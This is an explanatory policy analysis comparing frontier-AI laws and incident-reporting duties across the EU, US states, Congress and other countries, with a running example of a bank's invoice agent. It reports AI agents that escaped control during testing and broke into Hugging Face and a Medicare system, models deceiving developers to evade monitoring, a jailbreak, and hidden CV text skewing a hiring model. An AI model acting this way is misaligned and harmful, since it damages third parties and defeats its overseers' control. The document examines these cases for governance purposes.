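| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models | Provider tells the EU's AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay" | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, but doesn't approve it first | Monitor the system, keep logs and stop using it if it becomes dangerous, but only for high-risk uses and only from December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers, by methods they choose and publish | Developer tells the state within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nobody under this law | Nothing |
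| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers, by methods they choose and publish | Developer tells the state within 72 hours | Nobody under this law | Nothing |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers, with yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028 | Developer reports incidents to the state | The law relies on disclosure and audits | Its audit duty falls on developers |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies with very large systems assess the risks themselves | They send the results to the science ministry | The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation | Label AI output offered to the public, and do more for "high-impact" uses |
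| Singapore, framework for agentic AI (voluntary) | The organisation that deploys the agent | No deadline | Nobody | Limit what the agent can do and make named people accountable |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has one set of rules for models and another for the systems companies build on them. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products.

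Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for the providers that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, so a provider that leaves its agents' records unread for three months can still meet a five-day deadline.

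Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the provider duties. It can test a model itself and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20bn could owe up to €600m.

Little of what the provider learns from its tests has to reach the regional bank. Annex XI of the Act requires the provider to include evaluation results in its documentation for the AI Office. Annex XII lists what the makers of downstream products get, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and the technical requirements for integrating it. These makers must receive enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the list doesn't include test results, and the provider may protect its trade secrets.

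The bank's rights also depend on whether it built or bought its invoice agent. If it built the agent on the provider's model, it probably counts as the provider of an AI system and can get the Annex XII information. If it bought the finished agent, the vendor gets that information, and the Act doesn't require the vendor to pass it on unless the agent counts as high-risk. A bank that buys a finished agent because it knows less about AI is therefore entitled to less information.

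#### When the operator has duties

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must stop using it and inform its provider and the authorities.

These rules wouldn't apply to an agent that pays invoices, though they would be sensible for one. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. High-risk systems are mainly safety components of regulated products, and systems for listed purposes such as choosing job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, however much money the agent handles. The bank's hiring application does have a listed purpose,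 so the human resources department will have duties that the payments department won't.

Under Article 25, an operator can become a provider. If the bank adapts its invoice agent to decide who gets loans, it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, so it takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, including testing and documentation. The original vendor must provide information and technical access unless it clearly said that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. This follows the principle that duties should go to whoever controls the change that creates the risk.

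The rule for changing a model is much harder to trigger. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold for companies that modify someone else's model at one-third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A vendor that fine-tunes it with 1% of the original compute uses 3 × 10^23 operations, about 3% of the threshold.

The threshold spares thousands of companies from paperwork but misses cheap changes, such as removing a model's safeguards.

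#### Sixteen months between the deadlines

EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission could enforce the duties of model providers from 2 August 2026, 16 months before the first date and two years before the second.

Suppose a provider finds in January 2027 that its model ranks job applicants worse when their CVs contain certain hidden text. The provider has to deal with any systemic risk and keep its documentation current. The vendor of the hiring application doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk rules, and the bank using the application doesn't yet have a duty under Article 26 to monitor or suspend it. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect that something was wrong before using them.

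The EU had a defensible reason for the delay: the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Still, for more than a year the EU can use the AI Act to punish a provider for testing its model badly, but not a bank for failing to monitor a system built on that model.

Gardhouse and colleagues see another difficulty in how the AI Office and national authorities divide enforcement. The AI Office supervises the model behind the bank's agent, while a national authority generally supervises a system that another company has built on that model. If the agent fails because of how the model and the system interact, each authority may see only part of the problem, much as the companies do.

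The AI Act also doesn't compensate anyone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, for harms such as injury, damaged property or lost data. A bank whose agent sends $40,000 to a thief would have to rely on its contract.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model.

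The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but no official can use the law to block a release.

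SB 53 is clearer than the EU's Act about models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of how it assessed these risks, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. So if staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are right that unreleased models are too dangerous to release, California should be receiving some information about them. But the companies write the summaries, and the law keeps them out of public records.

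The EU AI Act is ambiguous about whether its duties cover models used only internally. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's binding articles, exempts some purely internal uses of a model, but it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

#### How SB 53 works in practice

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify". Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check their claims. The approach is meant for situations where acting too early could entrench bad rules but waiting could leave people unprotected.

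So far California has trusted companies more than it has verified their claims. The report identifies several choices the state still has to make well, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones. It also recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The attack on Hugging Face appears to fall outside at least three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that SB 53 recognises. Two require death or bodily injury, from the theft or alteration of a model's weights or from loss of control of a model. Another requires a catastrophic risk to have caused harm. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and there is no sign that the damage approached the law's $1 billion threshold.

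The remaining kind fits better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's agents did this. A law meant to give the state early evidence should clearly cover such an obvious warning.

A shorter deadline wouldn't solve this. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August 2026. If the incident had counted, California's deadline would have been 27 August and a 72-hour deadline would have been 15 August, both before OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. But nobody was injured, so the deadlines would probably not have applied. Even if they had, OpenAI would have reported to an American state, which could have passed the news on but didn't run the affected website.

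SB 53 and the EU's Act also provide no way to combine related incidents that are individually too minor to report, and neither requires providers to report near misses, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A provider might lose control of its agents dozens of times without any one case being serious enough to report, although the pattern would be far more informative than a single case.

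#### Two states that followed

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company can still take a long time to make that determination. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act much closer to California's.

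Tam reports in *United States*, a law firm's guide for AI developers, that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. This goes further than California's law, which requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. However, a compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised, so a company that promises weak tests can pass.

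The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this kind of safety framework. Such frameworks are easy for governments to agree on, partly because each provider still writes its own.

### Do the state laws bind an ordinary operator?

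The regional bank has no duties under SB 53, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. New York's law likewise applies to large frontier developers.

A very large bank that fine-tunes a frontier model may be an exception. SB 53 counts the compute used in a model's original training together with any later fine-tuning. On one reading, a bank with revenue above $500 million that fine-tunes a model already over the compute threshold has trained a frontier model and is therefore a large frontier developer. It seems unlikely that legislators wanted a bank to publish a plan for catastrophic risk because it fine-tuned a model for a routine task such as reading invoices. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, which gives the state a chance to clarify them.

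Other laws do bind operators. American banking regulators require a bank to report a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred. A company that provides services to the bank must tell it as soon as possible about an incident that disrupts those services for four hours or more. The vendor of the invoice agent could well be such a company. These rules contain no AI provisions, but they give the bank a firmer right to prompt notice than any of the frontier laws. They would help if an attack shut the agent down, but not if the agent paid the wrong supplier without disrupting service.

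Courts have also begun to apply existing law to AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. An operator that lets an AI agent deal with customers should expect the same argument to fail.

They also cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which an American federal court let a claim go ahead on the theory that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling suggests that the vendor of the bank's hiring application could be sued as well as the bank, though the court didn't decide whether anyone had discriminated.

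Tam advises businesses that use frontier models to review their contracts for new safety and reporting duties, restrict what AI systems can do, and have a way to switch off autonomous functions. This is close to what Article 26 will require of some European operators, but American businesses would take these steps to protect themselves.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The case, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, is the most direct test so far of whether a provider can be liable for what its models do while it is testing them.

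Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53.

The nuisance claim is useful to the state because it doesn't depend on a contract with OpenAI or on SB 53's high thresholds. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California wants the court to weigh the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing. This argument is meant to protect victims like Hugging Face and Services Australia, which never agreed to OpenAI's tests.

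OpenAI's knowledge of the danger is central to California's case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The earlier warnings inside the company, in May and June, could help the state show that the attack was foreseeable. Knowing about a danger first can count against a provider in court even if no statute required it to tell anyone.

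According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. International Business Times UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the numbers are right, outsiders had heard about roughly a third of the cases, and the rest came to light through an investigation rather than through the reporting rules.

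In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. His comparison with other laboratories is fair, since models from Anthropic and Google also broke into other organisations' systems. But a common practice can still be negligent, as in the tugboat case, and the attack on Hugging Face was much larger than those break-ins.

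The financial penalties look small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI was already spending more than that each day to search its records. A court could reach a much higher figure if it counted violations differently, for instance by counting misleading statements. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

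The court orders could matter more, because if California wins, a judge could forbid certain ways of testing models or require monitoring during tests. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop dangerous work. Such an order would give a court some of that power, though only after the harm and a long lawsuit. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements, such as the White House Accord, and on laws written for other purposes, such as the export-control law it used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

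A House bill has advanced furthest of the main proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

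The bill is the core of the Great American AI Act, a longer draft by the same pair. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. These would probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, when the sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's wording. The bill would require developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and have outsiders check their work, with civil penalties for violations. It would give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, and it would let states adopt stricter rules.

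Senate negotiators have considered a broader approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their September draft combined a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies, and would override state AI laws. A provider that behaves unreasonably could breach a duty of care even if it follows every published procedure. Such a duty would also leave companies less certain about what they must do.

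#### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic has also been showing lawmakers a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's report on it. Developers would have to test their models and have them independently evaluated. They could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Department of Commerce.

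Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. No other department could suspend a model.

Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders. In June, for example, officials would have had to convince a court that the jailbreak of Fable 5 threatened a catastrophe.

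The same standard could make it hard to act in time. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that a model would cause $100 billion of damage within a year of release. The expected loss is $5 billion, but a judge might not call a 5% chance imminent. A model certain to cause $900 million of damage wouldn't qualify. A better rule would let the government delay a release briefly on weaker evidence, and require the stronger evidence for a long suspension.

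The 72-hour reporting period starts when the evaluator finishes, so an evaluator that sees something alarming in the first week of a six-week assessment could wait until the end to report it. If a danger is imminent, the period should start when the evaluator first has good evidence of it.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override certain state laws, including some in force in California. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate if there was no strong federal law, so its draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as strong.

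Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei went further and proposed requiring risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, not just before release. As in his June essay, he would let the government block models that failed outside tests. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would cover the period when outsiders now see least. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, said slowing down wasn't enough.

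#### The votes

If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the next Congress. If they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks the bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto would be hard without weakening it. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections may have the best chance because they seem to attract support in both parties.

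### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries can't regulate a frontier model where it is made, because no company trains one there. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents, as of 30 July 2026.

Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. Most binding duties fell on companies that deploy, buy or supply AI applications, often through authorities that already supervised those companies for other reasons.

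Counting provisions is a rough measure, since one well-enforced law can do more than 20 strategy documents. The paper is also a working draft. But its main finding would hold even if many of the counts changed, because a single binding evaluation duty outside the EU would have contradicted it, and the paper found none.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of systems that are trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further criteria. Schwab and colleagues treat this duty to assess risk as separate from a duty to evaluate a model. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a provider would hardly notice, and the government has said it won't impose fines for at least the first year.

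China, which has its own frontier developers, reviews many public chatbots before they launch. Companies must carry out a security assessment and register the service, but the reviews mostly concern forbidden content.

Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that countries without frontier developers can't realistically constrain American laboratories, and should concentrate on how people deploy AI instead of trying to regulate models. He has a point about enforcement, because a foreign provider may stop selling in a small country that orders it to run more tests.

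These countries might still benefit from the EU's rules, depending on the duty. A provider can give European customers full documentation and everyone else a short summary, because writing a second version takes little work. It is much less practical to train a safer model for Europe and a more dangerous one for other markets. A bank in Singapore may therefore get a model that the provider tested to European standards, but without the full documentation.

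Singapore has concentrated on the operator. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Under the framework, these organisations should assess the risks before deployment, limit each agent's access to tools and data, and decide which actions need a person's approval. They should also test the agent, monitor it in use, and train the people who work with it.

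This is more useful for the regional bank's invoice agent than anything in SB 53. A bank that followed it would probably require approval for payments to new accounts, which could stop the $40,000 from going to a thief. But the framework can't require an American provider to tell the bank what it found when testing the model without safeguards.
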